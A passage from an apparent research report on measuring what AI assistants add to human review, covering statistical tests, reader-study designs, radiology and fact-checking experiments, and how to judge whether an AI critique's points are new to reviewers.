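*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) develops a related test for the opposite question, whether human experts know anything that an algorithm lacks. The paper applies this test to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors were right 55% of the time, while the best cutoff on a standard risk score based on nine characteristics was right 79% of the time. But doctors can learn things the score leaves out, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners.

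The test pairs patients who are alike on all nine characteristics, then randomly swaps the doctors' decisions within the pairs. If the doctors have no other useful information, a swap is as likely to remove errors as to create them. Of 1,000 pairs, a swap would have created errors in 42 and removed them in 2. Chance would produce a result this lopsided less than once in a thousand times, so the doctors knew something the score did not capture, even though they were less accurate than the score.

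For oversight, the company would reverse the roles, pairing outputs that received the same verdict from the reviewer and swapping the assistant's signals. In the example, the reviewer passed 140 outputs. If the company paired these at random, about 22 of C's 30 new flags would be on a flawed output whose partner was sound. Swapping the signals in any of these pairs would create errors, and no swap could remove any. A random shuffle would leave all 22 flags in place about once in four million tries. R would have only about four such pairs, and a shuffle would leave all four in place about once in 16 tries.

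This test shows whether there is new information, but not how much. With several thousand outputs, R would pass it easily while adding only 3 points of accuracy. The test works best alongside ACIV, as a check that a small estimate is not just noise.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024), a later paper, looks for the cases where human judgments add information to algorithms' predictions. It uses 500 X-rays that eight algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a collapsed lung. The radiologists were no better than the algorithms overall. But among the 148 patients (nearly 30% of the total) for whom all eight algorithms gave a positive result, one radiologist correctly cleared 43% of those without the condition while catching 84% of those who had it.

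A company could take the outputs that all its reviewers passed and check whether the assistant can tell the flawed ones from the sound ones. An assistant can help most on these outputs, and good average accuracy on other outputs may hide a failure on them.

### What a verdict leaves out

All of these methods use decisions to represent what people know. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) justify this in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* by arguing that any information people use will eventually show up as variation in their behaviour. This is reasonable for information people use, but reviewers also know things they don't act on.

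Suppose the reviewer in the example suspected 12 of the 30 new flaws that C finds, but was not sure enough to flag them. All 30 would still count as new in the recorded verdicts. If the reviewer suspected only those 12 outputs, someone making perfect use of the reviewer's knowledge would have flagged them and reached 86% accuracy without help. C would then add 9 points instead of 15.

But if the reviewer had also suspected 24 sound outputs, only one suspicion in three would be right. Without help, the reviewer would still do best to pass all the suspected outputs, and C would still add 15 points. The size of the error therefore depends on how often the suspicions were right, which the verdicts can't show.

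Confidence reports can narrow the gap. Suppose the reviewer gave a 40% chance of a flaw to the 12 suspected outputs and 10% to the others they passed. If only verdicts were recorded, all of these outputs would be marked "sound". A model fitted to the percentages would predict a flaw in every output marked 40%, since all 12 were flawed, and the estimate for C would fall to the correct 9 points. The reviewer doesn't need to be well calibrated for this to work, as long as the reports distinguish the suspected outputs from the rest. The deepfake analysis has this advantage over the X-ray analysis because its participants reported percentages.

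Written notes can capture more, including which point worried the reviewer. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Wu et al., 2026) shows how to include text in the calculation. A language model lists the findings that appear across a set of reports and marks which ones each report contains. A statistical model then combines these findings with another source of information. In a test on radiology reports, adding 12 findings to a vision model's prediction raised accuracy from 0.819 to 0.839. For oversight, the findings would come from the reviewer's notes, and the calculation would estimate how much the assistant adds to them.

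The method can drop findings that are too rare to estimate reliably, even if an expert would consider them important. This could be a serious problem when reviewers are looking for rare but dangerous flaws. Asking reviewers for notes may also change the review, since writing down a doubt may lead them to investigate it.

*ComplLLM* raises another difficulty, that people may learn from the signals they see. Better records of past decisions don't solve this. If the reviewer starts to notice the kinds of flaw that C points out, C will add less information than we would estimate from those decisions.

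Missing knowledge can also make the assistant look less useful than it is. Suppose a program has two parts that exchange distances. Each part is equally likely to use metres or feet, and the program is flawed if they use different units. The reviewer knows which unit one part uses, and the assistant reports the unit used by the other. Knowing only one unit doesn't help predict whether the two match, so the reviewer's recorded verdict is a guess. Combining that verdict with the assistant's report still wouldn't help predict whether the program is flawed, so the ACIV would be zero. But after reading the report, the reviewer would know for certain.

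*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes a puzzle with the same structure, in which each signal is worth 0 alone and the two together are worth 1/4, the entire variance of a yes-or-no fact with even odds.

The verdicts overstate what the assistant adds if the knowledge they leave out makes the assistant's signal less valuable, and understate it if that knowledge makes the signal more valuable, as with the units. Knowing that the reviewer and the assistant are substitutes overall is not enough to determine the direction of the bias. Chen and Waggoner give an example of two signals that each contain a shared fact and one half of a puzzle like the one with the units. When the shared fact is worth more than the puzzle, the signals are substitutes as a whole, but their puzzle halves are still complements. A verdict that reflected only the shared fact would therefore make the assistant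 look less useful than it was.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues partly account for complements by using the Shapley value, which averages each signal's contribution over every combination of the other signals. They acknowledge that this covers only recorded signals. In the units example, if the record included the note "the first part uses metres", the calculation would capture the assistant's full value.

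## Comparing reviewers with and without the assistant

Recorded decisions can show how much an assistant could add if reviewers used it perfectly. To measure the actual benefit, a company has to compare what reviewers decide when they have the assistant with what they would have decided without it. Nobody can observe both for the same judgment, because a reviewer who has read a critique can't then judge as if they hadn't. Experiments therefore need a substitute for the missing decision, either from another reviewer or from the same reviewer at another time.

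A realised benefit of zero could mean that the assistant offered nothing new or that reviewers didn't use what it offered. Researchers can often tell which by also estimating added information from the experiment's unaided decisions.

### Where the unaided decision comes from

Since at least the 1970s, medical imaging researchers have compared how well people read images under different conditions. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several clinicians read a set of images, for example with and without software that marks possible abnormalities. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) notes that, for a given number of cases, a study has the most statistical power when every clinician reads every case.

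In a parallel design, researchers randomly assign reviewers to two groups and give the assistant to only one. The difference between the groups estimates the average benefit for reviewers of this kind. No reviewer judges the same output twice, so memory of an earlier judgment can't affect the result. But reviewers differ in skill, and if one group happens to get the better ones, their skill will look like an effect of the assistant. Large groups make this unlikely, but they are expensive. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) considered separate groups impractical for professional radiologists unless the effect was extremely large.

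A cheaper option is to have each reviewer judge some outputs with the assistant and others without it. This removes differences in skill between the groups, but reviewers may learn from the assistant and use what they learned when they work alone. Someone who has seen assistant C object to a date may start checking dates. The unaided baseline would then be too high, and the benefit would look too small.

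In a sequential design, the reviewer gives a verdict, sees the assistant's output and may then revise the verdict. This estimates what the assistant adds for someone who has already made a judgment. The estimate can be too low if reviewers are reluctant to abandon their first answer (anchoring). It can also be too high, because reviewers get a second look at the material under review and may notice something they would have found anyway with more time.

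*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) is a mammography study in which the aided reading always came second. It argues that the second look was probably not a major source of bias, because the readings were fast and remembering an image need not make a reader more accurate. But a reader can benefit from looking at an image longer without remembering it from the first reading. Giving some readers a second look without the software would address the concern better. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, a more recent study, also had its six radiologists read each X-ray first without software and then with it, and acknowledges that it did not control for repeated exposure.

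In a crossover design, each reviewer judges every output twice, once with the assistant and once without, in sessions held some time apart. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, for example, readers interpreted half the cases with AI and half without, then swapped after a month. The design estimates the benefit of having the assistant from the start by comparing the same people on the same cases. Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues (2010), in *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, report that crossover is considered the most valid design, and that sequential reading is cheaper and faster but may be biased.

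The right study design also depends on how people will use the assistant. The FDA gives sequential reading as an example of how to test software that clinicians consult only after their own reading, and a crossover study as an example for software they can use throughout. A company that plans to show reviewers a critique from the start would learn less from a sequential study, because its reviewers will never form an independent first answer in actual use.

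### How long do reviewers remember?

The main threat to a crossover study is that reviewers remember an output from the first session. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, reviewed 110 imaging experiments and found 68 whose designs might allow this. In 15 of the 68, all readers saw at least one condition in the same position in the order. If the aided session always comes second, for instance, memory of the first session could make the assistant look better than it is. Researchers can roughly cancel these effects by having half the reviewers start with the assistant and half without it.

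Testing reviewers with the assistant first can also bias the comparison, because they may remember its output when they later work without it. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 cases with marks on the images, then read them again without marks at least two weeks later. Any marks they remembered would have improved the unaided readings and made the benefit of the marks look smaller.

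The median gap in the experiments Haygood and colleagues reviewed was 14 days, while the FDA recommends at least four weeks. Earlier studies found that readers recognised medical images slightly better than chance after gaps of minutes to a few days, and that 50 days was enough to remove conscious memory of them. Research on other kinds of pictures found that memory fell sharply over the first month, but that what remained might last a year.

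A longer gap between reviews isn't always better. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, which found gaps ranging from a few hours to two months, warns that people's standards for a diagnosis may change during the gap. It also notes that difficult cases are especially easy to remember. This could be a serious problem in oversight, since a reviewer who spent an hour finding a bug may remember it for much longer than a radiologist remembers one X-ray among hundreds.

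### Known answers and realistic work

Most of these studies use past cases with known answers. The alternative is a trial during real work, but then researchers can't tell which problems every reviewer missed. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* makes this point about breast screening, where a missed cancer may be found only at a later scan or when the woman develops symptoms. One such trial took more than seven years to collect its data.

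Researchers usually add abnormal cases to a study so that they don't need thousands of healthy ones. The FDA warns that readers who realise this may read differently. It permits adding difficult cases, but advises against choosing cases by how well the software does on them. An AI company could easily make this mistake by testing an assistant on the flaws it is known to find.

### What should the assistant have to beat?

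Researchers also have to decide what reviewers in the comparison condition get. Each choice leads to a different meaning of "new".

| Comparison condition | What counts as new |
|---|---|
| No help | Anything the reviewer would have missed in an ordinary review |
| Equal extra time | What the reviewer would still have missed after looking for longer |
| Ordinary web search | What the reviewer would not have found by looking it up |
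| Sham assistant | What comes from the assistant's content, beyond the effect of being prompted to look again |
| The AI's bare answer | What an explanation or critique adds to the AI's verdict |

With assistant C, the reviewer's accuracy rises from 80% to 87%. Suppose reading C's output takes two minutes, and the reviewer would have found eight more flaws by working alone for those two minutes. Accuracy with equal extra time would then be 84%, so C's benefit would be 3 points instead of 7. Both figures are correct. The relevant one is 7 points if reviewers without C would finish sooner, and 3 points if the company could give them the extra time.

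A sham assistant is harder to design. It might give generic advice, or critiques written for other outputs. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, randomly placed highlights raised accuracy by 7 points, so a real assistant should have to outperform a sham of this kind. But a sham that confidently points out imaginary flaws could make reviewers worse, which would make the real assistant look better than it is. The marks in the eye-tracking study were similar to a sham. The researchers placed them by hand to be right 80% of the time and told the radiologists that an AI had made them. The same method could produce marks that contain no information.

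When the AI is accurate, reviewers could do well just by accepting its verdict (the deference baseline), so it is useful to compare showing them a critique with showing them only the verdict. If they do no better with the critique, they may not be learning anything from its reasons. The FDA also accepts a second clinician as the comparison for some software. That comparison may be the most relevant one for a company deciding whether to pay for an assistant or another reviewer.

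### Radiologists who saw an AI's predictions

Agarwal and colleagues ran one of the most informative of these experiments, with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patient cases. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray. The researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had used only the X-ray, so the history gave radiologists information the AI lacked.

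The experiment combined several designs because each had a different weakness:

- 159 radiologists each read 60 cases once, with 15 cases in each of the four conditions.
- 33 radiologists read 60 cases in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case.
- 35 radiologists read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

Radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session, so the two-week gap between sessions seems to have been long enough.

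The researchers scored each reading against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because definitive tests don't exist for many of the conditions. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists in the study. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random case with the condition above a random case without it, was 0.85. An ideal combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' judgments reached 0.88, so each had some information the other lacked.

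Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though their answers moved 18% closer to those predictions. Patient history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%, so the experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small benefit. The researchers are therefore unlikely to have missed a large average benefit from the AI.

The average effect combined gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but hurt when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, and hurt the performance of those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

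### How the radiologists combined the evidence

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update their beliefs. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log-odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × radiologist's own log-odds

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. For example, suppose a radiologist gives a condition a 50% probability, and the AI provides independent evidence that should raise it to 90%. With a weight of 0.26, the radiologist would raise it only to about 64%.

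Underweighting the AI can reduce its benefit but can't explain the harm, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough is still better off than one who doesn't move. The best-fitting model therefore includes a second mistake, a more general form of correlation neglect, which can lead people to update in the wrong direction.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI predicts a 30% chance that one patient has it. Taken alone, this prediction is evidence for the condition. But if the radiologist has already noticed a shadow for which the AI usually predicts 60%, the 30% prediction is a reason to doubt the shadow. A radiologist who treats it as further evidence for the condition will become less accurate.

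Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by how this mistake should affect the radiologist's answer. Error here is the distance between the stated probability and the experts' verdict (0 or 1), and it averaged 0.22 across the experiment.

| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
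| Radiologist moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Radiologist moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The large gain in a quarter of cases roughly cancels the smaller losses in the rest. This supports the explanation fairly strongly, because a model with underweighting alone predicts improvement in all three rows. However, the researchers did not preregister the model, and the sorting relies on their estimates of what each radiologist knew.

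The AI was an image classifier from 2019 that gave only probabilities. A modern assistant that explains which shadow it relies on might help radiologists notice the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues say their conclusions may not hold for generative AI.

### Fact-checkers with a search engine

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a later experiment in which members of the public judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that a statement was true. The model had no web access, and the researchers had adjusted its estimates to be well calibrated.

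Participants had a link to a Google search both with and without the AI. They reported using outside sources for 69% of statements without the AI's estimate and 63% with it. The experiment therefore measures what the AI added to ordinary search, minus whatever participants lost by searching less.

In the main comparison, each participant judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. Four of the arrangements appear below, along with the accuracy of the AI alone.

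| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

The AI's estimates raised people's accuracy by about 3.5 points, but assisted people were still slightly less accurate than the AI alone. The best results came from having people decide the statements the AI was unsure about, so people did add something. On those statements, showing them the AI's estimate made almost no further difference.

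The researchers also calculated that someone who made the best use of both the AI's estimates and the assisted people's answers could be 75.3% accurate, about 2 points above what the assisted people achieved. Imperfect use of the evidence therefore caused at least 7.7% of their errors. Unlike the radiologists, these participants gave the AI nearly enough weight but were overconfident in their own information. Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their use of the AI. The researchers suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the opposite, but two experiments on such different tasks can't establish this.

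### A shortcut and its main assumption

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky wanted to predict how well different arrangements would work without testing each one. They first showed 1,501 other people the AI's estimates and measured V(x), the probability that a person is right after seeing an estimate of x. When the AI's estimate was 50%, for example, people were right 62% of the time.

Averaging V(x) over all the AI's estimates gives the accuracy of people who see them. For people without the AI, the method uses V at the base rate, because they know in advance only that about 65% of the statements are true. The researchers call V a sufficient statistic because, under their assumption, a designer needs to know nothing else about how people behave.

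The assumption is that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, so a report of "50%" must lead to the same accuracy whether the AI is unsure about every statement or is certain about each one but reports only the average. The assumption can hold even if people put too much weight on their own views, but it usually fails if they have some of the same information as the AI. A reviewer who knew exactly what the AI knew would be guessing when the AI was unsure and always right when it was certain, even if the report showed "50%" both times.

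The method predicted the accuracy of all five arrangements to within 1.6 points, but it did much worse at predicting the benefit of assistance. It predicted that the AI's estimates would raise accuracy by 6.2 points, but in the direct comparison they raised it by 3.5. Part of the difference came from people with the AI, who did slightly worse in the second experiment than in the first. The rest came from people without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for them.

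This is a problem for anyone using the shortcut to measure added information. The people's and the AI's assessments were only weakly correlated here, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. The error could be larger for an assistant like R, which mostly finds what the reviewer already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* similarly objects that the assumption typically fails when overlap matters. The method is useful for choosing between arrangements, but it can't replace an unaided group.

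The researchers also used V to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The model alone was right 86.4% of the time, and people who saw its estimates would be right an estimated 83.0% of the time. The best arrangement would leave 13.9% of statements to people but reach only 86.7%. The researchers ran no new experiment with this model, so the prediction assumes that people would respond to its estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. The answer key also limits the comparison at this level of accuracy, since 12 of the 20 apparent model errors that the researchers checked involved a wrong or ambiguous label.

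### How many judgments are enough?

Researchers commonly plan for 80% power at 5% significance. This means that a study would detect a real effect of the expected size four times in five, and would report an effect one time in twenty if there were none. For two separate groups with accuracies p₀ and p₁, the number of judgments needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

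The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. For assistant C, p₀ is 0.80 and p₁ is 0.87, so n is about 437. Assistant R raises accuracy only to 0.81, a seventh of C's gain, so n is about 24,600, which is 56 times as large.

The formula assumes that all judgments are independent, but judgments by the same reviewer are usually correlated, because a careful reviewer tends to be right more often than a careless one on every output. If each reviewer makes m judgments with a correlation of ρ between them, the number of judgments needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 judgments per reviewer and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95.

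| Needed in each group | Assistant C | Assistant R |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments, if all are independent | 437 | 24,600 |
| Judgments, at 20 per reviewer | 850 | 48,000 |
| Reviewers | 43 | 2,400 |

Asking the same few reviewers for more judgments doesn't solve the problem, because at this correlation even an unlimited number of judgments from one reviewer provides only as much information as 20 independent ones. Judgments of the same output are also correlated, because some flaws are hard for everyone to spot. Both experiments by Agarwal's teams allowed for this in their margins of error.

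Having the same reviewer judge the same outputs with and without the assistant can greatly reduce the number of outputs a study needs. In the example, C changes 26 of the reviewer's 200 verdicts, 20 for the better and 6 for the worse. If other outputs followed the same pattern, a study would need about 206 outputs for C and about 2,350 for R, each judged both with and without the assistant. A real crossover study would need more, because people sometimes contradict their earlier verdicts even when nothing has changed.

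We therefore learn very little from a small study that finds no significant benefit. With 100 independent judgments in each group, researchers would detect C's 7-point benefit only about 27% of the time. If they saw no difference, the 95% interval would still run from roughly 10 points worse to 10 points better, which includes the true effects of both R and C. A significant result would overstate C's benefit, because the observed benefit would have to be at least 10 points to reach significance.

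A study can show that an assistant adds almost nothing only if it is large enough to rule out any benefit that would matter. The fact-checking experiment came close to this standard. With 80,000 judgments, it could reliably detect differences of 1.4 points, so the 0.2-point gain from showing people the AI's estimates on uncertain statements is good evidence that the benefit for those statements was small.

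## Judging which of the assistant's points were new

A trial can show that reviewers do better with an assistant, but not which of the assistant's points they had missed. When the assistant writes critiques, a company can identify those points by comparing the critiques with what reviewers noticed on their own.

### The annotation procedure

Annotators work through four steps:

1. Split the assistant's output into single points, each making one criticism of one part of the work.
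2. List the points that reviewers made about the same work before they saw the assistant's output.
3. Match the two lists, treating two points as the same only if they find the same fault with the same thing.
4. Label each of the assistant's points as correct or incorrect, important or unimportant, and new or already made.

The novelty rate is the share of the assistant's points that the comparison reviewers had not made. In the example, the reviewer had already found 54 of the 60 flaws that R reports and 30 of the 60 that C reports, so the novelty rate is 10% for R and 50% for C.

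The rate depends on how annotators split the text. Suppose a critique makes ten points and two are new. If an annotator splits one of the new points into three, the rate rises from 20% to 33%, although the reviewer learns nothing more. Annotators should therefore apply one rule to both lists. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, had a language model do the splitting. They told it to separate distinct points that share a sentence and to merge sentences that make the same point.

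A point can be new simply because it is wrong, so the other labels matter too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the study of AI criticisms mentioned earlier, describes an AI review that faulted a paper on Chinese air pollution for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper had corrected for it with an equation and several lines of explanation. A careful human reviewer would be unlikely to make this criticism, so it would probably count as new.

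Correct points can also be unimportant. Another AI review criticized a particle physics paper for leaving out details outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The physicist who assessed this criticism agreed that the details were missing, but explained that research teams at CERN keep them internally and nobody expects them to be published.

### New to whom?

A company that wants to know what a particular reviewer could learn should compare the assistant's points with that reviewer's own list. This comparison comes closest to measuring added information, v(A|H), though a new point may not change the reviewer's verdict.

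To learn what its whole review process would miss, the company should use the combined list of a panel. The novelty rate falls as the panel grows. If a second reviewer had found 12 of the 30 flaws in C's list that the first reviewer missed, only 18 of C's 60 points, or 30%, would be new to the pair.

A point can also be new because the evidence for it comes from outside the material under review. One of the AI reviews in the study criticised a molecular simulation program for solving an equation without safeguards. The review supported this with a warning that appears in the documentation of the software library the program used, but not in the manuscript.

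By contrast, when an AI reviewer compared a physics paper's equations with the submitted code, it found an ambiguity that no other reviewer had checked for. The human reviewers could have found it, but the expert who rated the criticism said such checks take too long to do regularly. Giving reviewers more time might replace an assistant that finds problems of this kind, but not one that brings in outside evidence.

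### Experts assess 2,960 criticisms

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applied a similar procedure to 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. In that study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the journals' human reviews and reviews by three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro). The AI models worked from manuscripts posted before peer review and could run submitted code and search the web. The researchers limited each AI review to five points. AI reviews averaged 4.2 points, and human reviews averaged 8.8.

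The matching rule separates a criticism's target from its content. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another says that its colours are hard to distinguish, they have made different points about the same figure. If both say that the error bars are missing, they have made the same point, even if they support it with different evidence.

The choice of rule greatly affects how redundant the AI reviews appear:

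| Share of one human reviewer's points also raised by | Same target | Same target and same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

Three AI reviewers often criticize the same part of a paper as a human reviewer but find a different fault with it. If we compared only which parts they criticize, the AI reviewers would seem to repeat most of what the human says.

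Of the AI points, 26.0% had no counterpart in the human reviews of the same paper (95% interval 15.9% to 34.5%). Each paper usually had three human reviewers, so the share new to a single reviewer would be higher. When one AI point was compared with one human point, the two matched about 5.1% of the time. A human review had 8.8 points on average, so each AI point had an average of about 0.45 counterparts in it. At most 45% of AI points can therefore have had a counterpart, and at least 55% would have been new to a typical reviewer. This estimate is rough because the interval for the 5.1% runs from 0.3% to 9.0%.

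The scientists' ratings show whether the unmatched points were any good:

| Share of AI points rated | No human counterpart | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.8% | 84.4% |
| Significant, if correct | 57.6% | 63.5% |
| Well supported, if correct and at least marginally significant | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| Correct, significant and well supported | 48.1% | 54.8% |

Most of the new points were correct. They were about as likely to be correct as the other points but somewhat less likely to be significant. Multiplying 26.0% by 48.1% suggests that roughly one AI point in eight was new, correct, significant and well supported, or about one such point for every two AI reviews.

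AI and human reviewers seem to overlap most on serious problems. One AI reviewer raised 36.3% of the human points that the scientists rated highly on all three measures, compared with about 27% of human points overall. Fichtl and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different set of reviews, where GPT-5 raised 46% of the concerns they classed as essential but only 12% of the minor ones. An assistant's new points may therefore be less important than its average point. If so, a company that multiplies the assistant's novelty rate by the average value of a point would overestimate what the assistant adds.

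### A second person would also say something new

A novelty rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much another person would have added. Human reviewers in the study raised 25.8% of each other's points, so about 74% of one reviewer's points would have been new to a colleague. A company choosing between an assistant and a second reviewer should measure the novelty rate of each.

Reviews by different AI models overlapped much more than reviews by different people. About 21% of the pairs of points from two AI reviews matched, compared with about 3% from two human reviews. Both percentages are low because each point is compared with every point in the other review, and most of those concern something else. At the average review lengths, an AI point had about 0.9 counterparts in another AI's review, compared with about 0.3 for a human point in another human's review. A company that already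 uses one AI assistant would probably learn much less from adding a second than it did from adding the first.

These results come from papers that went on to be published in selective journals, so the reviewers may have had few fatal flaws to find. The scientists could also tell which criticisms came from AI, and this may have influenced their ratings. Finally, human reviewers may leave out points they noticed but thought too minor to mention. This would make some AI points look new when they were not, and could help explain why the unmatched points were less often significant.

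### How reliable is the matching?

The study had 65,704 pairs of points to compare, far too many for people to check. The researchers used GPT-5.4 as a judge and tested it on 164 pairs that they had labelled by hand. It was right about 92.7% of them, recognising 87.1% of the true matches and wrongly matching 3.2% of the pairs that were different. They then corrected the results for these errors with a standard formula:

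true share of matches = (observed share − 0.032) / 0.84

The correction matters most when matches are rare. For points from two human reviewers, the judge found matches in 6.0% of pairs. The formula reduces this to about 3%, so nearly half of the apparent matches were probably mistakes. The estimated error rate of 3.2% comes from three errors in 94 pairs, and none of the test pairs came from two human reviewers.

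False matches are a bigger problem for the novelty rate, because an AI point stops counting as new if it matches any human point on the paper. If the judge's errors were independent, a new AI point compared with 20 human points would have about a 48% chance of at least one false match. The errors probably cluster on a few ambiguous points, which would make the effect smaller. But a correction based on single pairs does not account for the repeated comparisons, so the true novelty rate could be well above 26%.

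Two matching methods can also give similar totals while matching different points. Fichtl and colleagues compared a language model that had read the paper with a cheaper method that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning. The two gave almost the same average coverage of human concerns (37% and 36%), but their sets of matched pairs overlapped by only 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. A third method, which counted shared words, gave 13% coverage. The cheaper method may be good enough to compare assistants on average, but not to tell a reviewer which points are new.

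People can check a sample of the automated matches. Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026), in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, compared AI and student reviews of 72 statistics projects from a graduate course. They judged 75% of the automated matches clearly correct and 7.4% incorrect, with the rest open to dispute. But this check covers only the pairs the software matched. If the software misses a match, the AI's point will look new, and nobody will notice the error unless they also check the unmatched points. A company measuring novelty should check the unmatched points first.

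Another safeguard is to require evidence for each match. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied reviews of the files that tell coding agents how to behave in a software project. Two people judged whether each AI review had raised each human concern, and counted a match only if they could quote a continuous passage that raised it. This makes every match easy to check. But the rule may exclude a concern that an AI review raises across several separate passages, which would make the AI's points look more novel than they are.

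### Do annotators agree?

In 27 of the 82 papers in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a second scientist rated the same criticisms. The two scientists agreed on whether a point was correct 85.8% of the time, but they called most points correct, so two people labelling at random at the same rates would have agreed about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.28. The researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by lopsided ratings and was 0.82.

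When the scientists rated significance on three levels, they agreed only 59.9% of the time. One annotator's rating of a particular point as important is therefore weak evidence, though averages over hundreds of points can still be informative. A company could have two people label each point and report how often they agree.

The people judging the points should also not know where each one came from. Yang and colleagues, for example, sorted review comments into types of concern and added the reviewers' identities only after finalizing the labels. Hiding the source is harder when AI reviews have a distinctive format, but annotators could first rewrite all the points in a common style.

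### Longer reviews cover more

An assistant can raise more of the points that humans make by writing more. Fichtl and colleagues generated reviews of 50 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*. GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in the human reviews. For the ICLR papers, GPT-5's reviews covered 52% of the weaknesses that humans had raised, while one human review covered 27% of those raised by the other human reviewers. For the journal papers, the figures were 33% and 14%.

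To adjust for length, the researchers calculated how much an AI review would cover if it contained only as many concerns as an average human review, averaging over every possible selection of that size. Suppose one of GPT-5's 36 concerns matches a concern raised by a human reviewer. A random selection of 11 would include it 11 times in 36, so the match counts as 0.31 instead of 1. After this adjustment, GPT-5's coverage was comparable to that of a human reviewer.

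The adjustment may be too harsh, because an assistant limited to 11 points would presumably choose its best ones. A direct limit avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues asked their AI reviewers for no more than 15 points, since the human lists usually had 10 to 12. Even so, the basic AI reviewer raised six or seven major issues per project that the students had not. The researchers did not check all of these issues, so some may be wrong.

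A novelty rate is also hard to interpret without the critique's length. A critique with 300 points and a novelty rate of 10% contains 30 new points, as many as C, but the reviewer has to read 270 others to find them. A company should therefore report the number of new points and the total length alongside the rate.

AI reviewers can also find a similar share of the issues humans raised but differ greatly in the new issues they add. Lee and colleagues gave some of their AI reviewers a checklist based on good practice in the field. All the AI reviewers found between 32% and 36% of the human issues. But one reviewer with the checklist pointed out missing comparisons with simpler models in about 13 of 16 projects from one semester, while the basic reviewer never raised this as a major issue. The basic reviewer more often found bugs in the code, such as an analysis that ran on simulated data instead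 of the real data. A company could choose between these assistants based on which kind of error its reviewers tend to miss.

### Novelty scoring in search research

Search engine researchers faced a similar problem, because a list of relevant documents may repeat the same facts. From 2002 to 2004, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests for search systems, had a novelty track. Systems received documents on a topic in a fixed order and had to pick out the relevant sentences, then select those that added information to the relevant sentences before them. Human assessors did the same task, and each system's score depended on how closely its selections matched theirs.

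This assumes the reader knows only what the earlier sentences said. For oversight, the reviewer's own notes would replace those sentences. The track's order also makes sense for a critique, since a point should not count as new when the assistant repeats it.

TREC also used nugget-based scoring to grade answers to open-ended questions. Assessors wrote a list of separate facts, called nuggets, and marked some as vital. An answer earned credit for each vital nugget it contained, in any wording, and lost marks if it was too long for the number of nuggets it covered. A company could adapt this by listing the flaws its reviewers missed and giving the assistant credit for finding them.

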